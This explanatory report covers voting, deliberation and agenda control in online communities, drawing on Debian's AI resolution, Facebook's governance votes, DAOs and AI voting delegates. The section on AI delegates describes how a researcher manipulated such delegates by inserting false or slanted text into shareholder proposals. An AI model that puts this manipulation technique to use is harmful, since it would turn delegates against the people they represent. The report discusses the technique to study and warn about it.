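# Deliberation, voting and control of the agenda in AI-assisted communities

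## The steps by which a group reaches a decision

Collective decision-making is how several people settle on one course of action for all of them. It happens in parliaments, clubs and online communities, such as the volunteers behind a piece of free software or the residents who use a city's consultation website. Members can vote by each giving a judgement or a ranking, which a fixed rule such as majority vote combines into one result. Theorists call this step aggregation. Members can also deliberate, exchanging reasons and information before a vote or in place of one, with everyone free to change their mind. In either case, someone or something has first decided which options to consider, and that choice can settle the result. AI systems now do some of the work of choosing options, deliberating and voting.

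### Five steps

A decision of this kind has five steps. Someone raises an issue, someone drafts options, the members discuss them, the group chooses, and it may later revise its choice. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, went through the first four steps in 2026 to decide whether its contributors may use AI, and it provided for revising the decision later.

A group can debate an issue at length without ever voting on it. In February, Lucas Nussbaum, a Debian developer, raised the issue of AI-assisted contributions with a draft resolution to allow them. Another participant objected on the mailing list, in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), that the draft minimised the ethical side and that Debian should take a clear stand against generative AI. The argument then mostly died down, and the news site LWN reported in *Debian decides not to decide on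 AI-generated contributions* that nobody had put a resolution forward.

Debian returned to the question of AI-assisted contributions in July. Its *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight rival texts, each with a named proposer and sponsors. They range from a ban on anything written with a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) to permission with conditions. Discussion lasted three weeks, and proposers kept revising their texts during it. One of them, Nussbaum, amended his twice, and the proposer of option 7 credited a rival option's wording as an influence. Voting took two weeks in August, and 425 developers ranked the options. The winner was option 5, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools and holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. The winning text allows the position to evolve without a new resolution, and the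 developers can also pass a new resolution to replace it at any time.

Voting is a method for the fourth step, choosing. Deliberation is mainly a method for the third, though it extends back into drafting, and it replaces the vote in groups that talk until they reach a shared position. The two are therefore rivals less often than the usual contrast suggests, and software for online participation reflects this. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) distinguishes platforms that add a vote to the discussion, such as LiquidFeedback, from those that only gather members' ideas and opinions, such as Polis.

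Different people can also take part in different steps. In the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, more than 52,000 people were active on an online platform, but most citizens could only write and endorse comments. Small panels of randomly selected citizens did most of the deliberating, and a plenary of citizens and politicians debated their recommendations. The process produced 49 proposals. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper on digital democracy, criticises the lack of transparency about how the public's input became those proposals. This criticism concerns the drafting step, and it could apply even to a community that discusses well and counts votes accurately.

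### Who may propose, and what happens if nothing passes

The *agenda* is the set of options that a group decides on, including their wording and order. The *agenda setter* is the person, committee, rule or AI system that determines which options reach the group, and when. A *proposal right* is the right to put an option on the agenda, as distinct from the right to vote on it. The *default* is what stays in force if no proposal passes.

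Under the constitution that Debian (2022) ratified, any developer can add an option to the ballot with the support of at least five others, out of 1,045 at the time of the AI vote. Each new option moves the end of the discussion to one week after the addition, within an overall limit that is normally three weeks, which makes it harder to introduce one at the last minute. Nobody can amend or withdraw the default option, "None of the above". The Project Secretary has a little power over the agenda, because the Secretary decides the order of the options on the ballot and can revise the one-line summaries that voters see beside them.

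A legislature with a single gatekeeper sits at the far end from this. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, model one using what political scientists call the amendment procedure:

1. There is an initial default.
2. The agenda setter proposes an alternative, and the members vote between it and the default.
3. Whichever wins becomes the default for the next round, and the agenda setter proposes again.
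4. The winner of the last round becomes policy.

Here, only the agenda setter can make proposals, which need a majority of the members' votes to pass. Members therefore cannot bring an issue to a vote if the agenda setter wants to avoid it.

### Condorcet winners

A group with more than two options can extend majority rule by comparing them in pairs. A *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, is an option that beats every other option in a one-against-one majority vote. The group doesn't have to hold these votes separately if each voter ranks the options, because a ranking shows which of any two options the voter prefers.

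Option 5 in the Debian vote was a Condorcet winner. In the official tally from Debian (2026), it beat each of the seven other proposals and the default, most narrowly option 2, Nussbaum's, by 203 to 148. (Nussbaum had also sponsored option 5, a reminder that helping an option onto the ballot and voting for it are separate acts.)

The same tally gives a rough idea of how much the agenda mattered. Suppose that every voter had ranked the remaining options in the same order, but that the ballot had been shorter:

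| Options on the ballot | Winner | Closest or deciding count |
|---|---|---|
| All eight and the default | Option 5: AI use neither endorsed nor prohibited, disclosure encouraged | 203–148 over option 2 |
| All except option 5 | Option 2: AI use allowed on conditions, contributors "should disclose" substantial use | 178–173 over option 6 |
| All except options 5 and 2 | Option 6: contributors encouraged to avoid AI where practical | 189–164 over option 4 |
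| Only option 1, the ban, and the default | The default | 144 for the ban, 257 against |

With the same electorate, the four ballots give four different results. The ban would have failed even if it had needed only a simple majority, and it needed three to one because it would have changed one of Debian's founding documents. None of this means that anyone rigged the August vote. Five sponsors were enough to add an option, so it would have been hard to keep option 5 off the ballot. But in a community where one person or one system writes the list of options, an option like that could be left out without any bad faith, and the voters might never learn that it was missing.

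### Majority cycles

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner to find. The smallest case needs three members and three options, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with it. Member 1 ranks the options A, B, C, from best to worst. Member 2 ranks them B, C, A. Member 3 ranks them C, A, B. The pairwise votes come out like this:

| Vote | Members for the first option | Members for the second option | Result |
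|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 and 3 | 2 | A wins, 2–1 |
| B against C | 1 and 2 | 3 | B wins, 2–1 |
| C against A | 2 and 3 | 1 | C wins, 2–1 |

A group of three can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by majority vote, even though each member ranks the options consistently. This is called a *majority cycle*. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three members would prefer the same alternative.

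The group could now vote in two rounds, with the winner of the first meeting the remaining option in the second. If it begins with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it begins with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it begins with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The option held back from the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result, provided the members vote for the option they prefer in each round and do not look ahead to the second.

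A ranked ballot like Debian's compares all pairs of options at once, so the agenda no longer sets the order of voting. It still needs a way to resolve cycles. Debian discards the weakest defeat among the options in the cycle, meaning the one with the fewest votes behind it, and repeats this until a winner emerges. In the three-member case the defeats are all equally weak, so the rule discards all of them and whoever holds the casting vote chooses.

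Other voting rules do not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions for every possible set of rankings. Two of the conditions are that the method always yields an ordering, never a cycle, and that no single member dictates the result. People disagree about how much this matters. Some agree with the political scientist William Riker that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, and others reply that nobody should have demanded all of Arrow's conditions.

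### Four jobs for AI

In this report, an *AI-assisted community* is a group that makes decisions together online, with an AI system doing part of the work in at least one of the five steps. These systems now do four jobs that affect the agenda.

Some AI systems draft options for a group to consider. An *AI mediator* reads members' opinions and drafts statements meant to win wide agreement. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes one such system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which wrote group statements from participants' individual opinions in a 2023 study with 5,734 UK residents. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a possible use earlier in the process. The developers of an online deliberation platform see potential in having generative AI draft agendas, which human experts would then vet.

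AI tools can summarise or mediate discussion. The city of Cambridge in England used one to analyse residents' comments on a neighbourhood design code, and its consultation team estimated that this cut the analysis time by about half, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. In Debian's vote, developers could consult an LLM-made comparison of the ballot options (Debian, 2026), which carried a warning that it might contain errors or mischaracterise the proposals. Debian hosted the comparison in the directory of Nussbaum, who had proposed one of the options.

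AI systems can help select which proposals people see. The OECD reports that in a 2021 experiment on Decide Madrid, the city's participation platform, software suggested other residents' proposals to each user based on that user's interests. Some kind of sorting is hard to avoid because, as Grossi points out, members of a large consultation contribute far more ideas than any one of them could evaluate. The platform can show everyone the same ranked list, where the top ideas get most of the reactions, or it can send different ideas to different people. If the sorting rule leaves an idea where few people see it, the idea has little chance of being considered, even though it is formally on the agenda.

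AI systems also stand in for absent members. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for users who may not know that a discussion is under way. A system that votes, ranks or argues on behalf of one person is an *AI delegate*.

Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, with AI sceptics the most reluctant. The survey did not show them any AI output, so it measured their reluctance in advance but not how they would react to a good summary.

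### Three views

AI-assisted communities get three main kinds of advice on making decisions. Advocates of voting say a group should settle disagreements by giving members an equal say and applying a fixed rule that anyone can check. Advocates of deliberating first say members should exchange reasons before they choose, or until they no longer need a vote, because no member knows everything the others know. Others advise watching the agenda, because the power to decide which options reach the group, and their wording and order, can outweigh both the vote and the discussion.

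A person can hold all three views at once, up to a point. They differ on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. One is whether a group that talks first decides better than the same people voting without talking, or whether its members mostly drift towards what the majority already thought. Another is how often majority cycles, which an agenda setter can exploit, occur outside textbooks, and whether voters who look ahead prevent this exploitation. Ali and colleagues prove that in a broad class of problems they do not, given enough rounds of proposals, so it matters how closely an online community resembles the legislature in their model.

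Discussion is the most contested of these points. Members who talk may notice a missing option and demand it, as Debian's developers could. They may also spend their three weeks arguing over the listed options and become more confident in a result that the list had already determined. If an AI system wrote the list, summarised the arguments or chose which proposals each member read, it matters whether members can still tell what it left out and whether they have any right to put it back.

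## The case for deciding by vote

People in a community often still disagree after everyone has had their say, and they need a decision anyway. Advocates of voting argue that if no member has a better claim than another to settle the matter, each should get one vote and the group should count the votes. The vote of a newcomer with no followers then counts as much as the founder's.

Voting also takes little time. If each of Debian's 1,045 developers spoke about AI for two minutes, hearing them all would take about 35 hours. Ranking nine options takes a few minutes, or an evening for someone who reads all the texts first. Anyone can recompute Debian's winner from the published tally, but nobody can check a moderator's judgement that a mailing list has reached agreement in the same way. The tally also records how many members preferred another option, which an agreed statement might hide.

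Voting also gives a say to members who don't argue. Long discussions favour people with free evenings, fluent English and a tolerance for conflict. A ballot requires none of these, and if it is secret, a member can oppose a popular colleague without suffering for it afterwards.

### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed that equal treatment goes a long way towards fixing the voting rule. Suppose that a group chooses between A and B. Each member votes for one of them or abstains, and the rule returns A, B or a tie. May's theorem states that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

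- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- If two members exchange their votes, the result stays the same (*anonymity*).
- If every voter switches sides, the result switches too (*neutrality*).
- If A is winning or tied, and one member moves towards A while nobody else changes, A wins (*positive responsiveness*).

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose each side has 50 votes. If every voter switches sides, the count is still 50 to 50, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to switch as well, so it can only be a tie. If a member who had abstained then votes for A, making it 51 to 50, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in A's favour, and any further votes for A keep it ahead.

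Communities often break one of these conditions on purpose. Debian's three-to-one requirement for changing a founding document violates neutrality, because it favors the existing text, and a chair's casting vote violates anonymity. May's theorem shows what a community gives up by adopting such rules, not that the rules are wrong. It also applies only to choices between two options, and it takes those options as given, regardless of who chose them.

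### The jury theorem

Another argument for majority rule is that it tends to find the right answer when a question has one, such as whether a software change will break older machines. Condorcet proved that if each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

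Take 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The sum is about 0.84. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the same arithmetic works against the group:

| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
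|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Independence is the demanding assumption. Suppose that one question in five comes with something that misleads most people, such as a mistake in a summary that everyone reads. On those questions each voter is right 35% of the time, and on the rest 60%. Each voter still averages 55%, but a majority of 101 is now right only about 78% of the time. It almost always gets the misleading questions wrong, so even a million voters could not push the figure above 80%. A large vote cancels errors that differ between people and keeps the ones they share. (Whether talking would correct a shared error or spread it further is a question for experiments that compare voting with discussion.)

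### Facebook's three votes

Both theorems assume that people vote. Facebook's experience suggests that online this can be the hardest part. In February 2009 the company changed its terms in a way that let it keep using people's information after they had left. After protests, it offered users a vote on future policies. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, describe the procedure:

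1. Facebook published a draft policy and took comments for thirty days.
2. If the draft drew more than 7,000 comments, users had seven days to vote on it.
3. The result bound Facebook only if at least 30% of active users voted.

Three of the twelve drafts between 2009 and 2012 went to a vote, the first of them without the comment stage.

| Vote | Voters | Share of users | Users' verdict on the draft | Outcome |
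|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 0.3% | 74% in favour | Adopted |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against | Adopted |

The threshold would have required about 60 million voters in 2009 and more than 300 million by the last vote in 2012. In 2009, users backed Facebook's draft, and an update to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that the company would ignore the threshold that time and treat the result as valid. When users rejected its drafts in 2012, Facebook applied the threshold, and the second of those drafts abolished the voting system. The rule was not neutral in May's sense, because Facebook could still have adopted its draft if every voter in December had switched sides.

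Facebook blamed low turnout. According to Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, the company had told users about the December vote by email and in their news feeds, and fewer than one in a hundred took part. But Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments and found users who had come across the notice a day late, in a spam folder or a secondary inbox. Schaeffer, another critic, wrote during one of the 2012 votes that Facebook would notify only the 2 million people who followed its governance page. The comments may have achieved more than the ballots, which is awkward for advocates of voting. The 589,141 votes against the draft changed nothing, but Schrage says the comments and talks with regulators led to changes. These included clearer language on sharing data with affiliated companies.

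Facebook's ballot asked users to compare long policy documents, in a vote that would almost certainly be advisory, so it would be unfair to conclude that they didn't care how Facebook treated them. Voting takes little effort if we count only marking the ballot, but the reading adds to it. In an interview for Kiger (2023), *Inside a Government Where People Are Paid to Vote*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, says that people open Facebook to see what their friends are doing, and that governing it is work. He adds that when few people take part, extremists willing to do that work can capture the process.

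### Votes weighted by tokens

Money might give people a better reason to vote. A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) is a group that uses a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to manage common funds or software. Members usually get one vote for each token they hold, and programs can carry out the decisions automatically.

Turnout is still low. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024), which used records from a popular voting platform and mostly covered large DAOs, reports an average participation rate of 6.3%. The top tenth of those who voted controlled 76.2% of the voting power used, but this figure does not describe how tokens are distributed among all holders. *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains by Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), cites both figures.

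Concentration of voting power on this scale can be dangerous. Cong and colleagues describe an attack in April 2022 on Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency. The attacker used very short-term loans to acquire enough voting power to pass two proposals, which drained about $181 million from the treasury. The vote count was correct under the project's rules, and anyone could check it.

A defender of voting can fairly reply that DAOs violate anonymity, the condition that makes members equal. Their record is therefore weak evidence against giving each person one vote. That system is harder to run online, because the community must know that each account belongs to a different person. Optimism, a blockchain project that Kiger describes, uses both systems. One of its two houses counts tokens, and the other gives each verified identity one vote.

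Optimism also tried to raise participation directly by distributing nearly $28 million worth of tokens to more than 300,000 users, mainly to reward those who had delegated their votes. Hall and a co-author found that this raised participation, particularly among small holders. However, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, which examines 48 DAOs, identifies delegation as one of the mechanisms that concentrate power, although it was meant to improve participation or security.

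Cong and colleagues contrast the 6.3% with the 70–80% participation in traditional corporations. Part of that gap probably reflects delegation too, since asset managers vote for their clients, often on the advice of two dominant advisory firms. Most small investors do not read the proposals either.

### AI delegates as a reply to low turnout

*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, makes the case for having software read the proposals that people won't read themselves. An AI delegate would learn a person's views from past votes and conversations, vote when those views were clear, and ask the person when they were not. A ballot could then have hundreds of items and more than two choices on each. The excerpt also argues that, because poorer people often vote less, giving everyone equal access to a delegate might make results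 reflect the whole community better than they do now.

This would extend the original case for voting to people who have no time even for a ballot. It would weaken the argument that anyone can check the result, however. An outsider could still recount the votes, but would find it much harder to establish that each delegate had voted as its owner wished. Researchers have tested that in several ways. (Some AI agents also draft the statements they vote on, which raises further problems.)

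In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, the system collected the text, forum discussion, voting pattern, similar earlier proposals and market data, and a language model chose an option. Its choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had voted on at least five proposals.

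These numbers are less impressive than they sound. Most of the votes were lopsided, with the winning option receiving 94% of the voting power on average. On another measure, which weights votes by tokens, the AI has almost no advantage (0.912 against 0.908). The votes in which a delegate could make a difference are the 156 contested ones, where the winner had at most 60% of the voting power. In those, the AI matched the outcome 54.2% of the time.

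Agreeing with the winner doesn't show that a delegate represents a member well. A member who opposes a quarter of all successful proposals needs a delegate that opposes those same proposals. Capponi and colleagues suggest that the system could substitute for an average voter, but they had told the model to pick whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, not to represent any particular member.

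In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) come closer to testing representation. They gave language models profiles of real voters, with details such as age, education and political interests, and had the models fill in ballots. They simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, drawn from US national elections and a participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose which local projects to fund.

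The simulated ballots were 84.5% consistent with the real ones when there were two options, 28% in a survey version of Aarau's vote with five projects, and 5.68% in the actual vote with 33 projects. The models were also less consistent with themselves than humans were when the ballot format changed. GPT-4o mini, one of the better performers, was 74.3% consistent, compared with 97.1% for humans.

The collective results from simulated and real ballots were more consistent, especially under proportional rules. One of these, the *method of equal shares*, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can fund only projects that the voter supported. A project wins if its supporters' shares can pay for it. The usual method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Consistency averaged 69.9% under the proportional rules, 31.6% higher than under the usual method.

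Majumdar and colleagues recommend proportional rules as a safeguard. They may be right, but their own explanation is a reason for some caution. Cheap projects need little support under equal shares, so many of them win no matter who votes. Even with 80% of the human voters missing, 84% of the winners stayed the same. Such a rule reduces the effect of bad ballots on the result, but it doesn't bring the delegates' ballots any closer to what their owners want.

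Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones would probably do better. It is unclear how much better they would do for Aarau, because a profile leaves out details that no model can recover, such as which playground a voter's children use. Removing voters' stated project preferences from the profiles reduced consistency by 18.1%, more than removing any other type of information. A delegate that can ask its owner questions would have an advantage over these simulations.

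Hall built an AI delegate for himself using Claude Opus 4.5 and a description of his views on corporate governance. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he reports testing it on a politically charged shareholder proposal at Microsoft. It recommended voting no, as he would have, and for the same reasons. He then added false claims about who supported the proposal, in a way that a human reader would not notice, and the delegate switched to yes. He found this weakness in about ten minutes.

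Hall built a second system, on an older model, to imitate a large proxy adviser, a firm that tells investors how to vote. Its advice matched the firm's on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, although small changes to his instructions shifted the rate noticeably. The system was harder to manipulate than his first, but he still reversed its advice on one controversial proposal by adding a visible section that framed the request favourably.

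These are one person's experiments on a handful of texts, and they don't give a failure rate. Hall also concedes that shareholders might notice such an odd addition to a proposal. But the experiments show that a delegate can represent its owner well on a text written for humans and fail once someone has rewritten that text for the machine, which gives extra power to whoever writes the proposal.

### Objections and replies

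Even a delegate that nobody attacks can share its mistakes with other delegates. If many members use the same model, their votes are no longer independent, and the jury theorem shows how expensive this is. Take the 101 voters again, each right 55% of the time. Suppose that some of them hand their votes to delegates that run on one model, which is also right 55% of the time and gives all of them the same answer:

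| Votes cast by the shared model | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 11 | 73% |
| 21 | 58% |
| 41 | 55% |

The model has only 41 of the 101 votes, but it decides almost every question because the other 60 roughly cancel out. Even if a better model were right 80% of the time, the group would be right only about 80% of the time, which is below the 84% that 101 mediocre but independent voters achieve.

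Real delegates would have different instructions and would not all vote alike, so this is close to the worst case. Hall nevertheless worries that a few systems could cast most proxy votes, and that proposers would then tailor their proposals to those systems. He suggests that AI companies offer ideologically varied models and warn users when a small change of wording would reverse a recommendation. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investor in blockchain projects. Supporters of delegates can also point out that human voters already share sources, and that replacing two proxy advisers with five different models might make votes more independent. That depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, and different instructions from their owners won't fix a factual error the models share.

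Xia and colleagues discuss limiting the share of voting power that AI agents can hold. To enforce a limit, the community would have to tell AI voters from human ones and stop anyone from registering many agents, which no current blockchain standard guarantees. They also cite experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and in which groups did worse than when everyone voted. The delegates in those experiments were not AI systems, but the jury theorem suggests why delegation could make groups do worse. Each delegation removes one independent judgement, so the delegate's judgement has to be good enough to make up for the loss.

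Another objection is that a system that can predict my vote still needs my permission to cast it, just as a pollster who could predict an election perfectly would have no right to cancel it. Abstaining can itself be a decision. Majumdar and colleagues accept this and confine their proposal to people who want to take part but face some barrier, such as poor digital skills. This limit is sensible, but a community can't easily tell these people from those who are indifferent or who stay away in protest.

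The usual reply is that the owner remains in charge. People already appoint human proxies, and those votes are generally accepted as legitimate. AI Frontiers suggests that a delegate could make a guess, check it with its owner, and learn from the answer how often it needs to ask. This works only for members who answer. The delegate would still have to predict the views of those who never do, and they are the members whose absence it was meant to make up for. Delegates could also make turnout figures meaningless. Software that voted for everyone by default could easily satisfy a rule like Facebook's 30% threshold, even if no person had looked at the proposal.

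Hall concludes that he would use his delegate as an adviser but not let it vote unsupervised. According to Xia and colleagues, none of the five AI governance systems they reviewed has run in a live DAO with real stakes. Finance may adopt such systems faster. Hall cites reports that JPMorgan is replacing its human proxy advisers with an AI system to help vote $7 trillion of client assets.

The excerpt in AI Frontiers also raises the worry that even a perfectly accurate delegate would let people skip the education, discussion and debate that give them political preferences in the first place. The excerpt traces this older view of how preferences form to Aristotle. Using a delegate presupposes instead that people already have preferences that a machine can discover.

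## The case for deliberating before or instead of voting

Advocates of deliberation side with Aristotle. They argue that a vote taken before any discussion records some opinions that people would have changed after talking. They make three separate claims, and a community could accept one without the others. Discussion might improve the group's judgement. It might make the outcome more legitimate, meaning that members who dislike it still have good reason to go along with it. And it might produce an option that nobody had in mind beforehand.

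### Reasons that others can accept

The claim about legitimacy owes a great deal to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). His discourse principle holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in a shared discussion (Habermas 1998). One conscientious person imagining everyone else's position is not enough, because people's lives and interests differ too much. For example, a forum moderator who writes in English may sincerely believe that an English-only rule would suit everyone, and members in Brazil could explain why it would not.

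The American philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed a similar test in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), under which an outcome is legitimate if and only if equals could freely agree on it after reasoning together. Because both tests require only that people could agree, a real group can pass them without reaching unanimity, but it has to rely on reasons that the losers could accept too. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson write that people who want to impose their will on others, as a majority does, must publicly give them reasons they can understand. In a dispute like Debian's, opponents can examine the argument that AI-written code might infringe copyright. If a developer says only that he can't stand such code, they have no argument to examine, and the group can only count his vote.

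Cohen accepts that even ideal deliberation may not bring agreement, and says that the group should then vote under some form of majority rule (quoted in Saward 2000, *Less than meets the eye*). Saward thinks deliberative theorists pass over this far too quickly. He asks whether a decision could be democratically legitimate without a fair vote open to all adults. If it couldn't, deliberation does not produce legitimacy in the way these theorists say. If it could, it is unclear what makes the decision democratic. He also points out that people can deliberate alone, by reading and thinking, and that nobody has said how far a real discussion may fall short of the ideal before its result stops being legitimate.

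Saward's argument is a strong objection to deliberating instead of voting, but a much weaker one to deliberating before voting. A community can hold that a fair vote is necessary and still think that the vote deserves more respect if an honest exchange of reasons came first. The argument also assumes that the community knows who its voters are, and some online communities don't.

### Pooling what members know

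The claim about judgement starts from how little most voters know. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, argues that reforms such as referendums and primaries have given power to people who have little incentive to think about how to use it, which makes them easy to manipulate. His remedy is the Deliberative Poll, in which organisers give a random sample of the population good information and arguments on each side, then record what its members think after discussing the issue. Fishkin takes the result to be the conclusion the whole population would reach if it could consider the issue under good conditions. Because that inference depends on those conditions, he lists things to check, such as whether the sample resembles the population in its attitudes as well as its demographics, and whether there are identifiable reasons for the participants' final judgements.

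The political theorist Hélène Landemore puts more weight on the differences between members. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) summarises this line of thought as the claim that a large and varied group of randomly chosen citizens can use its members' different opinions and knowledge to reach better solutions. But if members only vote, they may not share most of that knowledge.

Suppose three moderators are deciding whether to move their forum to new software. All three know it is cheaper and faster. One also knows that it doesn't work with screen readers, another that it would lose the old posts, and the third that the company behind it is about to close, but none of them has told the others. Each moderator sees two points in favour and one against, so they vote 3–0 to move. If they had talked first, they would have seen two points in favour and three against, and the news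 about the company would probably have been enough to decide against moving. No voting rule could have changed the result, because the ballots were unanimous.

Talking helps here only if each moderator mentions the drawback, and people in groups often discuss only what everyone already knows. Habermas (2006), in *Political Communication in Media Society*, says that whether deliberation improves political decisions is an empirical question. He cites small-group studies that suggest it can, but concedes that they give only limited support to claims about whole societies.

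### Options that nobody brought

A voting rule can only select from the options it is given, but people can revise those options while discussing them, as Debian's developers did with their texts.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a bigger example, in which the United States replaced its system for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics questioned whether it was fair to the elderly and whether it gave enough weight to medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables. Farrell and Han add that doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first but then had to include patients and donor families. Probably none of these groups would have written the final formula alone.

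The process was slow, taking a decade according to Farrell and Han and twenty years according to Tessler and colleagues. A community that needs a decision this month will get fewer new options from its discussion, and organisers can narrow the discussion further by how they choose and frame the topic.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin argues that a democracy struggles to have three good things at once: mass participation, political equality and deliberation of decent quality. He calls this a trilemma. Tessler and colleagues apply it to three familiar methods:

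| Method | Do many people take part? | Do they have an equal say? | Do they think the issue through together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open online forum | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Deliberative Poll | No | Yes | Yes |

One vote among millions almost never changes the result, so a voter has little reason to spend a weekend studying the issue. An open forum attracts people who want to study it anyway, and they are rarely typical of everyone else. A random sample avoids this bias by giving everyone the same chance of selection, but it leaves nearly everyone out.

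The sample can be small because, as Fishkin notes, its precision depends mainly on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, whether the community has ten thousand members or ten million. In practice, the sample is less accurate because some people decline the invitation.

Athens in the fourth century BC combined mass participation with deliberation by giving them to different bodies. In Fishkin's account, a Council of 500, chosen by lot, had to approve a proposal before the Assembly could consider it. About 6,000 citizens could then debate it and vote. To become law, it also needed a majority in another randomly selected group, which spent a day hearing the arguments for and against. The Council held a great deal of power over the agenda, but rotation spread that power around, and roughly every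 third citizen served on it at some point. (Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no part in any of this.)

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, hope that AI can loosen the trilemma. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, partly because they need venues and trained facilitators. A language model could prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate many discussions at once, and each extra participant would add only a little to the computing bill. This would reduce the burden on organisers more than on participants. Enríquez and colleagues say that rushing the work of understanding other people's views would lose what makes deliberation valuable, so members would still have to give up their free time.

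### Wikipedia

For decades, some online communities have preferred discussion to counting votes. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors decide by consensus, which is distinct from both unanimity and the result of a vote. Most of the time they don't need to discuss anything, because an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. When someone does, editors argue on the article's talk page. A much-cited project page, *Polling is not a substitute for discussion*, warns them not to settle the matter by headcount. Many still begin their comments with "support" or "oppose" in bold. Wikipedians call this a "!vote", after the exclamation mark that means "not" in many programming languages.

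Editors who get stuck can open a *request for comment*:

1. An editor posts a short, neutral question on the talk page and tags it.
2. A bot lists the question by topic and notifies volunteers who have signed up to hear about such disputes.
3. Anyone can comment, usually for about thirty days.
4. If the answer isn't obvious by then, an editor who took no part can close the discussion. This person weighs the arguments in the light of Wikipedia's policies and writes a statement of what the group has decided.
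5. Anyone who thinks the closer misread the discussion can ask other editors to review it.

Twelve editors who merely like a proposal can lose to seven who show that it contradicts a policy. This gives considerable power to the closer, the editor who judges the outcome of the discussion. Members can check that power only by reading the closer's reasons and challenging them.

If the closer finds no consensus, the earlier version of the article usually stays, so the default matters here as much as in a legislature. An editor who likes the existing text can usually keep it by prolonging the disagreement, without persuading anyone.

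For *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018), Jane Im, Amy Zhang and colleagues examined more than 7,000 requests for comment and interviewed ten editors who often closed them. About a third of the requests were never closed. Some didn't need to be, because everyone involved could see the answer, but many that would have benefited from closure went stale. Common causes were a vague or slanted opening question, bickering that made the page too long for a volunteer to want to read, and a lack of interest from experienced editors. A statistical model could predict with about 75% accuracy which requests would go stale, and it was nearly as accurate after only a week of discussion.

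Advocates of voting can fairly point out that a ballot has a closing date and that counting votes requires neither patience nor expertise. Wikipedia itself uses a secret ballot to elect its Arbitration Committee, which handles the most serious conflicts between editors.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including those for email. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. There is therefore no list of voters, and a company could try to win a vote by telling its staff to sign up. Working groups instead decide by what the IETF calls *rough consensus*, and the chair judges whether the group has reached it.

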